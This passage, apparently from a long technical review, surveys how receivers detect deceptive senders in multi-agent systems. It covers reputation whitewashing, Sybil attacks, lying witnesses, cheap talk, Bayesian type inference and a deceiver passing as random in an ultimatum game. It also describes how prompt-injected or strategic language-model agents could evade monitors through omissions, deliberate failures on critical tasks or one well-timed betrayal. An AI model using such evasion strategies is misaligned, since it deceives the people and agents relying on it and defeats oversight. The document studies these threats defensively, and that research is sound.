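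That agent's reputation would fall, but the agent would still get work. Under the paper's allocation rule, an agent with a reputation of zero is more than a third as likely to get a task as an equally skilled and equally busy agent with a perfect reputation.

Sobel's enemy decides when to lie based on the stakes, whereas the attackers in these two experiments follow a script and don't react to their scores. The experiments are good evidence that a score can catch agents that turn bad and stay bad, but they provide little evidence about an attacker that spaces out its lies or saves them for one valuable decision. Both systems also depend on a check that recognises bad work. A strategic attacker would look for lies that pass the check, and each of those would raise its score.

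### Leaving a bad score behind

If the biased sender in the running example takes a new name every 10 rounds, its average error under each name reaches only about 0.5 × √10 = 1.6 standard errors. This is well below the threshold of three, so the bias continues.

The receiver can respond by putting each new name on probation, recording its errors but giving its reports no weight. The liar would then keep each name longer, until about round 36, when it can expect to reach three standard errors. The table shows how often the liar's reports still count, and how much an honest sender that stays for 100 rounds loses to probation.

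| Length of probation | Rounds in which the liar's reports count | Rounds in which the receiver ignores the honest sender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 10 rounds | 72% | 10% |
| 20 rounds | 44% | 20% |
| 36 rounds | 0% | 36% |

To shut the liar out completely, probation has to last as long as detection takes. That burdens honest newcomers, especially if most of them don't stay long.

The receiver could instead keep a single record for all new names. If only the liar changes its name, the receiver detects the bias after the usual 36 rounds. If there is always one honest newcomer as well, detection takes 72 rounds, and the receiver learns only that new names are unreliable on average, so any resulting distrust also applies to the honest newcomer.

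*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves that a loss of this kind is unavoidable when names are free. In its model, players from a large population meet in random pairs. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can look up the full history of any name, but players can change their own names at any time.

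When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and almost nobody has a reason to misbehave. This strategy fails when new names are free, because a player can defect, take a new name and be treated as well as any other newcomer. Players could in theory deter this by all refusing to cooperate after any defection, but then one malicious player or one accidental keystroke would end cooperation permanently.

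What survives is a convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect against them just often enough to make starting again unattractive. If a tenth of the players leave each round, that is about 58% of the time. An established player that exploits a newcomer gets 2 and the newcomer loses 1, so the pair gets 1 between them when it could have had 2. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to

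$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha},$$

which is about 0.95 when α = 0.1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better if the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Established players must be sufficiently better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again, and taking the difference from newcomers is the cheapest way to create it. Starting everyone on low stakes would also deter cheats, but in this model it wastes more.

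Real communities impose dues on newcomers in various forms. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who sent goods to established buyers at once but waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear, and card traders who expected the person without a reputation to send their cards first. They also report that after a girl deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies, the group began verifying that members were such parents, and the atmosphere of suspicion put some newcomers off.

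Systems can also issue new identities with clean reputations by design. DynaTrust's replacement agent keeps the role of the agent it replaces, and in the 100-turn example its trust reached about 0.95 almost immediately. That is reasonable if the attack was in the old agent's memory. If the fault is in the underlying model or the role instructions, the system has given the same attacker a new identity and high trust.

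### Many names at once

A sender can use several names at once. With seven names in the running example, the liar would send seven of the 13 reports and could set the median to any number. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur named this the Sybil attack. He argued that without a central authority vouching for identities, the attack is always possible under realistic conditions.

If senders can create identities freely, one attacker can control as large a share of them as it wants. This undermines every guarantee that depends on a maximum share of bad senders, including those for the median, the trimmed mean, the message ensemble and centred clipping, so even these defences need some control over identity.

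Reputation helps only if new names start with little influence. Suppose six honest senders each have a beta score of 0.95 and the receiver weights reports by score. A new name starts at 0.5, so 12 new names together outweigh all six honest senders before any of them has sent a report. The receiver could start new names at zero or limit the combined weight of all newcomers to that of one established sender. Either rule prevents new names from outweighing the honest senders, but it also makes the receiver ignore most of what honest newcomers report.

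DynaTrust gives new agents full trust, and its jury consists of agents with relevant expertise, so an attacker that could register several agents in one narrow speciality might control the jury for that subject. Li and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated agents dominating a field could get past the checks by supporting one another.

Evidence from outside the messages can sometimes show that several names belong to one sender. The robots in the work of Yemini and colleagues, for example, can detect this from the pattern of a radio signal. Software agents that connect over the internet leave no comparable trace of their physical location.

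### False testimony about others

A receiver with no experience of a sender may ask other agents, called witnesses, about it. A lying witness can praise its accomplices or discredit honest rivals. Yu and Singh (2003), in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, address this by scoring the witnesses as well as the senders.

In their system, an agent assessing another agent finds witnesses through referrals from its neighbours. Each witness reports how strongly its own dealings with the other agent support trust, how strongly they support distrust, and how much remains uncertain. Witnesses may pass on only what they have observed themselves, because otherwise the same report could reach the receiver by several routes and look like independent evidence.

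Every witness starts with a weight of 1. Multiplying its stated trust and distrust by a lower weight moves the remainder into the uncertain category, so a discredited witness counts as uninformative and its testimony is not read in reverse. Once the receiver has formed its own rating ρ, it compares this with the probability *q* that the testimony implied, and updates the weight:

$$w\leftarrow w\,\big(1-(1-\beta)\,|q-\rho|\big).$$

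The constant β, which is unrelated to the β in DynaTrust, sets how harsh the penalty is. With β = 0.5, a witness whose testimony is off by 0.8 loses 40% of its weight.

Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents, 30 of them deceptive. Ten reported the opposite of their real rating, turning 0.9 into 0.1, while ten exaggerated slightly upwards and ten slightly downwards. The average error in the ratings receivers arrived at was 0.31 at the start, about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds and below 0.05 after 8,000. One randomly chosen agent asked a question each round, so 8,000 rounds amount to about 80 questions per agent. Learning whom to believe reduced the error more than asking more people did. After 5,000 rounds, going from one witness to six reduced it only from 0.20 to 0.17.

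The simulation assumes that witnesses behave consistently. Yu and Singh expect that the testimony of a witness that lied only some of the time would also lose weight, but less. A witness could still act like the enemy in Sobel's model, testifying accurately about most agents until it has enough credit to lie about the one that matters.

False accusations are also harder to correct than false praise. A receiver that believes false praise will deal with the bad agent and discover the error, but one that believes a false accusation may avoid the honest agent and never get the experience that would expose the witness. To correct such errors, receivers would have to deal occasionally with poorly rated agents, preferably when little is at stake.

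### What makes an identity costly

It is harder to whitewash a bad record or flood a system with names when each new identity costs something, and an entry fee is the simplest way to impose that cost. Senders pay the fee once per name, so it is a small expense for one that keeps its name for years but adds up for one that needs a new name every 10 rounds.

The drawback is that people differ in what they can pay. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which poor participants value money 100 times as much as wealthy ones. A fee high enough to stop the wealthy from cheating and starting again keeps the poor out. Repaying the fees to participants reduces the burden, but people who expect to leave soon would not recover their money, and others might stay only to collect. A slow registration procedure deters cheats without charging money, but the time everyone spends on it is lost.

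Unlike a fee, a deposit can be returned to honest participants. If a lie is worth *G* to the sender and someone proves the lie with probability *c*, a deposit *D* deters it only when *cD* is greater than *G*. For example, a lie worth 100 that is proven half the time requires a deposit of more than 200. Friedman and Resnick point out that somebody also has to decide when to confiscate the deposit. An honest sender that is wrongly excluded loses its deposit as well as its influence.

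Requiring legal names would make identities very hard to replace, but it would also prevent many legitimate anonymous activities. Friedman and Resnick mention support groups for people with AIDS, who may not want acquaintances to learn of their condition. Ford and Strauss argue that misbehaviour online usually results from disposable identities, not anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings where each attendee can get exactly one online persona.

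Friedman and Resnick's own proposal uses cryptography to give each person one anonymous name per community:

1. A participant creates a new pair of cryptographic keys, which will serve as the pseudonym. The private key signs messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key.
2. The participant disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, and sends it to an intermediary with a request signed in their real name.
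3. The intermediary checks that this person has not already received a pseudonym for that community, then signs the disguised key without being able to read it.
4. The participant removes the disguise. The intermediary's signature remains valid, so the participant can now prove that the pseudonym is genuine and the only one they have.

The intermediary knows who has a pseudonym but not which pseudonym each person has. It could still guess by watching which new name appears soon after a request, so a careful participant waits a random time before using a new pseudonym. In the model, this arrangement restores the full cooperation that permanent names make possible. Newcomers don't have to accept worse treatment at first, because taking a name they can't replace commits them to behaving well. The intermediary must be able to recognise each real person, so the scheme moves the identity problem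 to the intermediary without eliminating it.

A "one per person" rule needs another step for software agents, because one person can run thousands of them. A certificate would have to belong to the person or company behind the agents, and the receiver would have to add every agent's behaviour to that owner's record. The owner then has a reason to control its agents, but an honest agent may lose influence because another agent with the same owner misbehaved.

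DART combines several of these measures. It registers each agent's cryptographic identity, skills and deposit on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Kumal and colleagues measured the speed and cost of these operations on a local test network. They did not test whether the deposit keeps attackers from coming back, because excluded agents in their simulation never try to register again.

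### A verified sender can still send a false message

The biased sender in the running example could sign every report. The signature would prove that the holder of a particular key reported 10.5 and that nobody altered the number on the way, but the true value would still be 10. A signature lets a receiver add the error to the sender's record and stops other senders from using that name, but it provides no evidence about the quantity being reported.

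A valid signature and a good reputation don't show who is controlling an agent. After a prompt injection, the agent's messages still carry a valid signature and benefit from the reputation it earned before.

The protocols that connect language-model agents mostly deal with identification and access. In *Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, Shi, Du and colleagues survey security research on systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to one another. An MCP tool publishes a "tool descriptor" and an A2A agent publishes an "agent card", each stating what the tool or agent can do and under what constraints. These descriptions help other agents find a service and establish where it comes from, but they don't record how it has performed.

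Shi and colleagues argue that systems commonly check an agent's identity once and then leave it with fixed permissions, even if it later reads something that corrupts its plans. An agent allowed to read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. The researchers prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break its permissions. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computation will finish, and that is known to be impossible. The proof does not rule out useful checks on particular agents.

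Their proposal is to reassess trust before each action and compare it with the harm the action could do:

$$\frac{\text{trust in the agent's current beliefs and plan}}{\text{risk of the action}}\ \ge\ \theta.$$

If the ratio is high, the agent proceeds by itself. If it is middling, a person has to confirm, and if it is low, the system refuses. Trust here depends on where the agent's information came from and what it now intends to do, so a long good record is not enough to permit a dangerous action. This guards against a sender that behaves well until the stakes are high. However, trust is hard to measure because a deceptive agent will also try to make its plan look harmless.

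## Inferring a sender's type, and when behaviour does not reveal it

A reputation score only summarises what a sender has done, whereas a type also predicts how the sender will act in new situations. A receiver can therefore prepare for a sender that lies only when the stakes are high by including that type among those it considers.

The receiver starts with a prior probability and a model of behaviour for each type on the list, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. It then chooses the action with the best expected result, weighting each type by its posterior probability.

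Albrecht and colleagues study a general algorithm of this kind. For each action the receiver could take, it evaluates the possible futures under every type and weights them by the posterior probability of that type. The number of futures grows exponentially with the number of moves considered, so practical versions consider only a few moves or sample some of the futures.

### How quickly evidence builds up

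If a report in the running example misses the true value by *d*, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the biased and honest types is

$$\ln\frac{P(d\mid\text{biased})}{P(d\mid\text{honest})}=0.5\,d-0.125.$$

This quantity is measured in nats, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7. The biased sender's errors average 0.5, so each round gives 0.125 nats on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.13.

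A prior of 1/7 means odds of 1 to 6, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1. To get from one to the other, the receiver needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 114:

$$n=\frac{\ln 114}{0.125}=\frac{4.74}{0.125}\approx 38.$$

This is close to the 36 rounds that the three-standard-error test needed, but it is only an average. After 38 rounds, the posterior is above 95% about half the time and still below 47% in roughly one case in six.

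Bayes' rule protects better against false exclusion than a three-standard-error test applied after every round, which would eventually exclude every honest sender. For an honest sender, the accumulated likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 at every round and has at most a 1 in 114 chance of ever reaching 114. Across all six honest senders, the receiver therefore has at most about a 5% chance of ever becoming 95% sure that one of them is guilty, however often it checks.

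The calculation treats each sender separately. A receiver that knows exactly one of the seven is biased can learn faster by comparing them, because evidence that one sender is honest makes each of the other six slightly more likely to be the biased one.

This inference depends on the receiver considering the right types. If a sender adds 0.2 instead of 0.5, the average evidence of dishonesty is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.125, or −0.025 nats per round. The receiver becomes steadily more certain that this sender is honest, because its behaviour is closer to the honest model than to the only dishonest one. With these two types, any constant bias below 0.25 has the same result.

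### Acting on the prior or on the posterior

Learning a sender's type is useful only if it changes what the receiver does. In the running example it hardly changes anything, because subtracting 0.5/7 from the mean removes the bias whoever is responsible. The type matters more when the receiver must treat senders differently. Suppose helping a teammate gains 10 if the teammate is cooperative and loses 30 if it is adversarial, and one teammate in seven is adversarial. A receiver that acts on the prior helps everyone and gains 4.3 on average. If it knew each teammate's type, it would help only the cooperative ones and gain 8.6 on average.

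*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies this distinction to teams of learning agents. Each agent is either cooperative (type 0) or Byzantine (type 1). Nature picks the types at the start of an episode, and they stay fixed until it ends. An adversary controls the actions of any type 1 agent. The experiments allow at most one adversary at a time.

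Let θ be the list of everyone's types, π the policy of the cooperative agents, π̂ the adversary's policy and V_θ the team's expected return. A team that acts on the prior chooses

$$\pi_{\text{ex ante}}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_\theta p(\theta)\ \min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(\pi,\hat\pi).$$

A team that acts on the posterior replaces *p*(θ) with the probability of θ given the history *H* that an agent has observed:

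$$\pi_{\text{ex interim}}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_\theta p(\theta\mid H)\ \min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(\pi,\hat\pi).$$

In both cases, the team prepares for the most harmful adversary of each type. The names come from game theory, where *ex ante* means before a player learns anything about the types and *ex interim* means after it has learned something but not everything. Li and colleagues argue that earlier robust methods are *ex ante*. These methods train one policy to do reasonably well against every possible traitor, which can make the team too cautious with loyal members.

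To compute an exact posterior over types, an agent needs the other agents' policies, which a deployed agent does not have. Each agent therefore estimates the types from its own history, using a neural network trained on episodes in which the true types are known. The adversary learns faster than the team during training, so the team always trains against a close to worst-case attack.

The tests used three tasks. In a simple matrix game, the state determines whether agents earn a reward for matching actions or for different ones. In a foraging task, four agents collect food together on a 12 by 12 grid. In a battle from the video game StarCraft II, four units fight three. The experimenters trained a worst-case adversary against each finished defence and let the adversary control each agent in turn.

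In all three tasks, agents that acted on their beliefs earned close to the highest reward possible under attack, about as much as agents that were told the true types. Without an attack, they did as well as agents trained only to cooperate. Li and colleagues also tested random teammates, distorted observations and attacks trained against other defences. Averaged over all these conditions, the belief-based agents beat the alternatives by 5.8% in the matrix game, 5.9% in foraging and 25.5% in StarCraft II.

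The StarCraft II battles show how agents fight worse without a belief about their teammates' types. Agents that acted on the prior spread their fire over two enemies. In one battle, the adversary moved forward as if to help, and two damaged agents retreated, as they would have with a real ally covering them. This left a third agent exposed, and the enemy immediately destroyed it. The belief-based agents concentrated their fire on one enemy, and a healthy agent moved forward to shield two weak ones.

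These adversaries do harm by acting and send no messages, so the results apply only indirectly to false reports. The adversary trained against the finished defence, so it could have learned to hide its type if hiding had let it do more harm. In that case, agents that knew the true types would probably have done clearly better than agents that had to infer them. They did not, so an adversary in these tasks apparently could not do much extra harm by passing for a loyal teammate.

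### Whether the belief reaches the true type

Li and colleagues also claim, in their Proposition 2.3, that as time goes to infinity, the policy that acts on the posterior does at least as well against the worst-case adversary as the one that acts on the prior. The proof, in their appendix, relies on the belief converging to the true type. It assumes a finite number of types, each with a prior probability above zero, but doesn't assume identifiability. It cites a 1986 paper by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman on the consistency of Bayesian estimates.

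Without identifiability, that step can fail. After *n* observations *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the odds between types A and B are

$$\frac{P(A\mid H_n)}{P(B\mid H_n)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(o_t\mid A,H_{t-1})}{P(o_t\mid B,H_{t-1})}.$$

If both types produce the same distribution of observations, every fraction in the product equals 1, so the odds between them never change. If these are the only two types, the posterior always equals the prior.

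The proposition's conclusion can then fail too. Suppose there are three types, A, B and C, with priors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The receiver cannot tell A from B but can easily rule out C. One response works against A and C, and the other works only against B. A receiver that acts on the prior picks the first response, which has a 60% chance of working. If the receiver updates instead, it rules out C, considers B more likely than A, and switches to the second response, which leaves it worse off if the true type is A. Updating still does better on average over A and B, but the proof is supposed to establish an advantage for each type separately.

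Theorem 1 of Albrecht and colleagues applies when a sender's type never changes and the receiver's list of possible types includes the true one with a positive prior. Under these conditions, the receiver's predictions of future behaviour eventually become as accurate as desired, but the receiver may not learn the type.

Their example of two types that differ only in how readily they retaliate shows why a partner can be sure of a player's type only if the types keep behaving differently often enough for the evidence to grow without limit. Each time the partner defects, the player may switch to defecting permanently, with probability 0.1 if it is patient and 0.5 if it is impatient. Suppose the partner initially considers both types equally likely, defects once, and sees the player switch immediately. The impatient type was five times as likely to do that, so the partner's belief that the player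 is impatient rises to 83%. It then stays there, because both types behave identically after switching.

The theorem guarantees that a defender's predictions will eventually become accurate, but it doesn't specify when. Suppose one type is always honest and another is honest until round 1,000 and then lies. If the sender is the second type, the receiver's belief stays at the prior for 999 rounds, and its predictions become accurate only after the first lie.

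The guarantee also fails if a sender changes type, as an agent does when an attacker hijacks it. Suppose one type always takes action A and another always takes action B. The usual rule multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions, so once the receiver has seen both actions, each type has a probability of zero and the posterior is undefined. Albrecht and colleagues therefore consider a rule that adds the probabilities instead. With this rule, the receiver can learn how often a sender has each type, but they prove this only for types whose behaviour eventually stops overlapping and becomes predictable.

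In the running example, honest and biased reports are always random and overlap heavily. If the receiver added likelihoods, its belief that the biased sender is biased would settle at about 15%, barely above the prior of 14.3%. Adding likelihoods copes with changing types, but it is therefore almost useless for detecting a small, steady bias.

A third rule tracks combinations of the senders' types. A receiver needs this rule if, for example, two senders are never adversarial at the same time. With two types, the number of combinations doubles with each additional sender, so seven senders have 128.

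When the types are distinct and fixed, inference can be fast. Albrecht and colleagues ran their method on 78 two-player games with ten candidate types, always including the true one. It often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20. The choice of prior still affected payoffs thousands of rounds later, because different priors led to different opening moves, and the opponent adapted to those moves before the receiver had identified its type.

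### Senders that prefer not to be told apart

An adversary has good reason to avoid being identified. Suppose a receiver must decide whether to rely on a sender. The receiver gains 1 by relying on a cooperative sender, loses 3 by relying on an adversarial one, and gets 0 if it declines. Either type of sender gains 1 when the receiver relies on it. Before the receiver decides, the sender can send any message without penalty.

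If only cooperative senders said "you can rely on me", the receiver would believe the message, and an adversarial sender would gain by saying it too. The same is true of any other message that persuades the receiver, so no message that both types can send freely can separate them. Economists call it pooling when different types behave the same way.

The receiver must decide using only its prior. If 10% of senders are adversarial, it relies on everyone and gains 0.6 on average. If 30% are, relying on everyone would lose 0.2 on average, so it declines every offer, including those from the 70% who are cooperative. With this many adversaries, the receiver averages 0.7 less per encounter than it would if it could tell senders apart, and every cooperative sender is worse off too.

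Messages that are free to send and impossible to verify are called cheap talk. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) explains that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which all senders send the same message and the receiver ignores it. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, because the receiver would ignore an informative message, and the message it receives now is the same from every sender.

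Informative equilibria can exist alongside babbling. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) studied a sender that knows a number the receiver has to act on but prefers a different action from the receiver. They showed that the sender in effect divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof but confirmed that such equilibria exist.

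For example, suppose the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants its estimate to be exact, the sender wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high, and each one's loss is the square of the gap between the estimate and what it wants. The receiver can't trust precise reports, because the sender would inflate them. But it can believe a report that the number is "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and it responds with estimates of 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that sees 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it is indifferent. A sender that sees a lower number prefers the lower estimate, and one that sees a higher number prefers the higher estimate, so neither has a reason to misreport.

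If the sender wants the estimate to be only 0.01 too high, it can credibly distinguish up to seven intervals. If it wants the estimate to be at least 0.25 too high, only babbling is possible, meaning its messages carry no information. Messages can carry more information when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer.

False statements do harm when the receiver does not know whether the sender tells the truth or reverses it. Sobel shows that if messages in a cheap-talk equilibrium swap meanings and the receiver adjusts, the same information gets through. A sender that always answers yes-or-no questions with the opposite of the truth is as useful as an honest one to a receiver that knows its habit.

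One way to break pooling is to make sending the message reduce the sender's payoff, and reduce it more for adversaries. In the example of whether to rely on a sender, being relied on adds 1 to the sender's payoff. The receiver could require a test that subtracts 0.2 from a cooperative sender's payoff and 1.5 from an adversarial sender's. Only cooperative senders would take the test, so taking it would reveal their type. Such a test is hard to find. If it subtracts 0.2 from both types' payoffs, both will take it and the receiver learns nothing.

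### Defences that model other minds

Some defences try to identify a sender's type despite pooling by modelling what the sender believes and wants, an ability called theory of mind. Piazza and Behzadan's trust score is a simple form of this. It checks whether a sender's next action fits the observation it reported. The receiver doesn't build a full model of the sender's beliefs, partly because that takes a lot of computation in large teams.

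The check relies on adversarial senders acting inconsistently with their reports. A sender that plans ahead can avoid detection by choosing its action first and then reporting something that would justify it. In the grid-coverage task, an agent that wants to go left could report that the team has already covered everything to the right. Its move then looks exactly like a cooperative agent's, while teammates that believe the report stay away from free cells the agent can collect later. The check still limits such a sender to lies that fit its actions, but many false observations can justify the same move.

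Piazza's dissertation, *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), warns that agents that learn while competing for scarce resources may develop strategies that look cooperative but serve other goals. It also notes that the field still lacks a comprehensive framework for analysing deceptive agents. Piazza and Behzadan recommend using their check alongside other defences.

A more sophisticated receiver could consider how the sender expects it to react, the sender could take that reasoning into account, and so on. Alon, Barnby and colleagues call the number of such levels an agent can handle its depth of mentalising. A receiver cannot correctly model a sender that reasons one level deeper, because that sender's reasoning includes a complete model of the receiver. The deeper sender can work out which behaviour the receiver will take as innocent and behave that way, as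 a deceiver does in an ultimatum game in the next section.

A model of a sender's type also depends on what it counts as behaviour. Language-model agents sometimes deceive by leaving things out, and *The Structure of Deception in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a 2026 master's thesis, points out that a monitor that classifies individual messages cannot observe these omissions. A type model can count silence as behaviour, but only if the receiver has some idea of what the sender knew and when an honest sender would have spoken.

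### When harm gives the sender away

An adversary that always behaves exactly like an honest sender does no more harm than one. To do more harm, it usually has to behave differently at some point, which gives the receiver evidence of its type.

In some cases, the harm a sender does is proportional to the evidence it gives about its type. One example is a receiver that relies on a single sender and loses the square of its error. In the running example's notation, a constant bias of *b* adds *b*² to the expected loss each round and yields *b*²/2 nats of evidence, provided that the receiver's list of types includes one with that bias. Raising the probability of that type from 1/7 to 95% takes 4.74 nats, so the sender does about 9.5 units of harm before the receiver reaches 95%. This total is the same for any bias, but a smaller bias spreads it over more rounds.

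A sender can do more total harm with a smaller bias if the harm per round is proportional to the bias, as it is for a robot that adds up reports of its speed. A sender with a bias of 0.5 is detected after 38 rounds and adds 19 to the total by then. With a bias of 0.1, detection takes about 947 rounds, and the sender adds 95.

A receiver can try to provoke differences in behaviour rather than wait for them to appear. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that if an agent acts the same way whether or not a statement is true, its behaviour cannot reveal whether it believes the statement. The paper therefore suggests changing the agent's inputs and observing whether its behaviour changes. Similarly, a receiver could ask a sender questions whose answers the receiver already knows, or vary how much appears to be at stake.

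Such tests carry risks. In the example of the patient and impatient players, the only way to tell them apart is to defect, which may end cooperation permanently. The algorithm of Albrecht and colleagues accounts for this by evaluating each action on both what it would reveal and its other consequences. A test also fails if the sender recognises it.

Deliberate failures can also look accidental. Suppose one task in ten is critical, and an honest agent fails at 5% of its tasks by chance. An adversary that deliberately fails at half of the critical tasks, and never at ordinary ones, also fails at 5% of its tasks. A receiver that models only how often each type fails cannot distinguish the two.

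If the models also include which tasks are critical, each task yields about 0.13 nats on average, slightly more than a round of the running example. Moving from 1/7 to 95% then takes about 37 tasks, during which the adversary fails at about two critical ones. Whether the receiver can identify the types therefore depends partly on what it records. A better model doesn't help if the receiver can't tell which tasks are critical, or if critical tasks are so rare that two failures are a disaster.

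A single betrayal is the hardest case, because the receiver gets its first evidence only when the harm is done. An enemy like the one in Sobel's model of credibility can behave perfectly until then, so the receiver's belief stays at its prior. The receiver can still use that prior to decide how much to risk. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the sender is adversarial, relying on the sender is worthwhile only when the possible loss is less than nine times the possible gain. A long record of good behaviour should not raise that limit if an adversary would have built the same record.

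## Detecting a sender that imitates an expected type

A receiver that uses Bayes' rule can only choose among the sender types on its list. If the sender is something else, the receiver settles on the listed type that fits best, and a sender that knows the list can behave so as to control which type that is. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) models such a sender and proposes a defence. The receiver checks whether the sender behaves as any expected type would, without trying to work out the sender's plan. If no type fits, the receiver switches to a policy under which deception doesn't benefit the sender.

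The ℵ (aleph) in the name stands for opponents outside the receiver's model. IPOMDP is short for interactive partially observable Markov decision process, an existing framework for agents that plan while uncertain about one another.

### Depth of mentalising

Depth of mentalising is the number of layers of "what you think I think" that an agent can model. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, illustrate it with a person who waves to a friend in the street and gets no wave back. The simplest explanation is that the friend didn't notice. A deeper one is that the friend noticed and chose to ignore the wave. An even deeper one is that the friend planned the whole encounter to upset them.

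The model numbers the depths from −1:

- **Level −1** has no model of anyone else. It acts at random or reacts to what just happened.
- **Level 0** tries to work out which kind of level −1 agent it is facing.
- **Level 1** models a level 0 agent, including what that agent believes about it.
- **Level 2** models a level 1 agent, and so can expect an attempt to manipulate its beliefs.

Each agent assumes that the other is exactly one level below it, so a level 0 receiver always has the wrong model of a level 1 sender.

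### A deceiver that passes for noise

The main test is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round the sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing.

The level 0 receiver expects one of three types of sender. The random type makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often, whatever the receiver does. The other two seek payoffs, one wanting to keep at least 0.1 of each unit and the other at least 0.5. Both start with an offer near zero, raise it after a refusal and lower it after an acceptance.

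The receiver should refuse low offers from a payoff-seeking sender until they improve. It should accept any offer from a random sender, because refusing won't improve later offers. A level 1 sender can predict both responses and strongly prefers the second. It therefore opens with a fairly generous offer, which a payoff-seeking sender would be unlikely to make. Once the receiver has concluded that the sender is random, the sender offers very little and the receiver keeps accepting.

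The settings that Alon, Schulz and colleagues used for the same game make the arithmetic simple. Their payoff-seeking senders open with zero almost every time, and are about 22,000 times less likely to offer 0.1. A random sender offers 0.1 once in 11 rounds. If the receiver starts by giving each of the three types a probability of one third, a first offer of 0.1 leads to

$$P(\text{random}\mid 0.1)=\frac{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac1{11}}{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac1{11}+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac1{22{,}000}}\approx 0.999.$$

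Repeating the low offer doesn't undo this. A payoff-seeking sender whose offer of 0.1 has just succeeded would try zero next, so another 0.1 is again far more likely to come from a random sender. A random sender produces 12 identical offers with probability (1/11)¹², the same as any other sequence of 12, so the repetition doesn't count against the random type, even though a person would find it suspicious. Bayes' rule only compares the listed types with one another, so a type can come out as the most probable even if it explains the offers poorly.

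The random type's flat probabilities only partly explain why the deceiver passes for random, because the receiver's belief also depends on what the other types predict. Senders in the 2026 paper are noisier, and each 0.1 increase in an offer makes a payoff-seeking sender only about 2.7 times less likely to make it. The formulas as printed therefore imply that repeated offers of 0.1 should point towards a payoff-seeking sender. But in the simulations, the random type remains the most probable throughout the game, so the simulations probably depend on a detail the formulas omit. Alon, Schulz and colleagues also found that, with much noisier senders, the deceiver still passed for random but the receiver was less certain.

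On average, the deceiver kept 40% more than the receiver expected when the minimum share it would accept was 0.1 of each unit, and 70% more when the minimum was 0.5. The preprint, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), gives the same figures.

A receiver may include a random or "noise" type in its list of possible senders because honest senders make mistakes, but a deceiver can then pass as noise. The noise type assigns some probability to every behaviour, so no behaviour can rule it out. A receiver that attributes messages to noise also stops resisting, because it assumes it can't influence the sender. Removing the type wouldn't solve the problem because, as Alon and colleagues point out, a sender benefits from deception whenever the receiver treats some other type more favourably than the sender's own.

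### Reasoning one level deeper

One response is to have the receiver reason more deeply about the sender. Alon, Schulz and colleagues simulated a level 2 receiver that recognised the false randomness and deceived the sender in turn, refusing low offers as though it had higher demands. This pushed the sender that aimed to keep at least half into offering more.

The extra depth hurt the receiver against simpler senders. A level 2 receiver needed five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for a level 0 receiver, because it had to consider that the randomness might be faked. It did worse against simple payoff-seeking senders. Their very low offers didn't match what it expected from a level 1 deceiver, so it took the senders for random and accepted. Those senders would have offered more after a refusal, but the receiver never refused.

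Researchers have tried to train language models directly in this kind of reasoning. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 250 synthetic games of Avalon, in which two of five players secretly work to sabotage the others' missions. Each round comes with a written analysis by an honest investigator, who considers both the possibility that each other player is innocent and the possibility that they are guilty. For strong suspects, the investigator also considers what the player wants the investigator to believe.

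They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. The best trained version named both saboteurs, and nobody else, in 18 of the 25 games. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18 right, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 16. Without the training, Qwen3-8B got 12 right.

The gain carried over only partly to 20 games played by people. The best version named the right pair of saboteurs in seven games, while the untrained model did so in eight with one prompt and four with another. Training did improve the model's round-by-round suspicions. But every game has exactly two saboteurs, so the results don't show how often such a detector would accuse someone in an honest team. Saad and colleagues have not tested it outside Avalon.

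A receiver that reasons more deeply also remains vulnerable to a sender that reasons one level deeper still. The tests that Alon and colleagues propose avoid this escalation because they require only a model of how the *expected* senders behave.

### Testing whether any type fits

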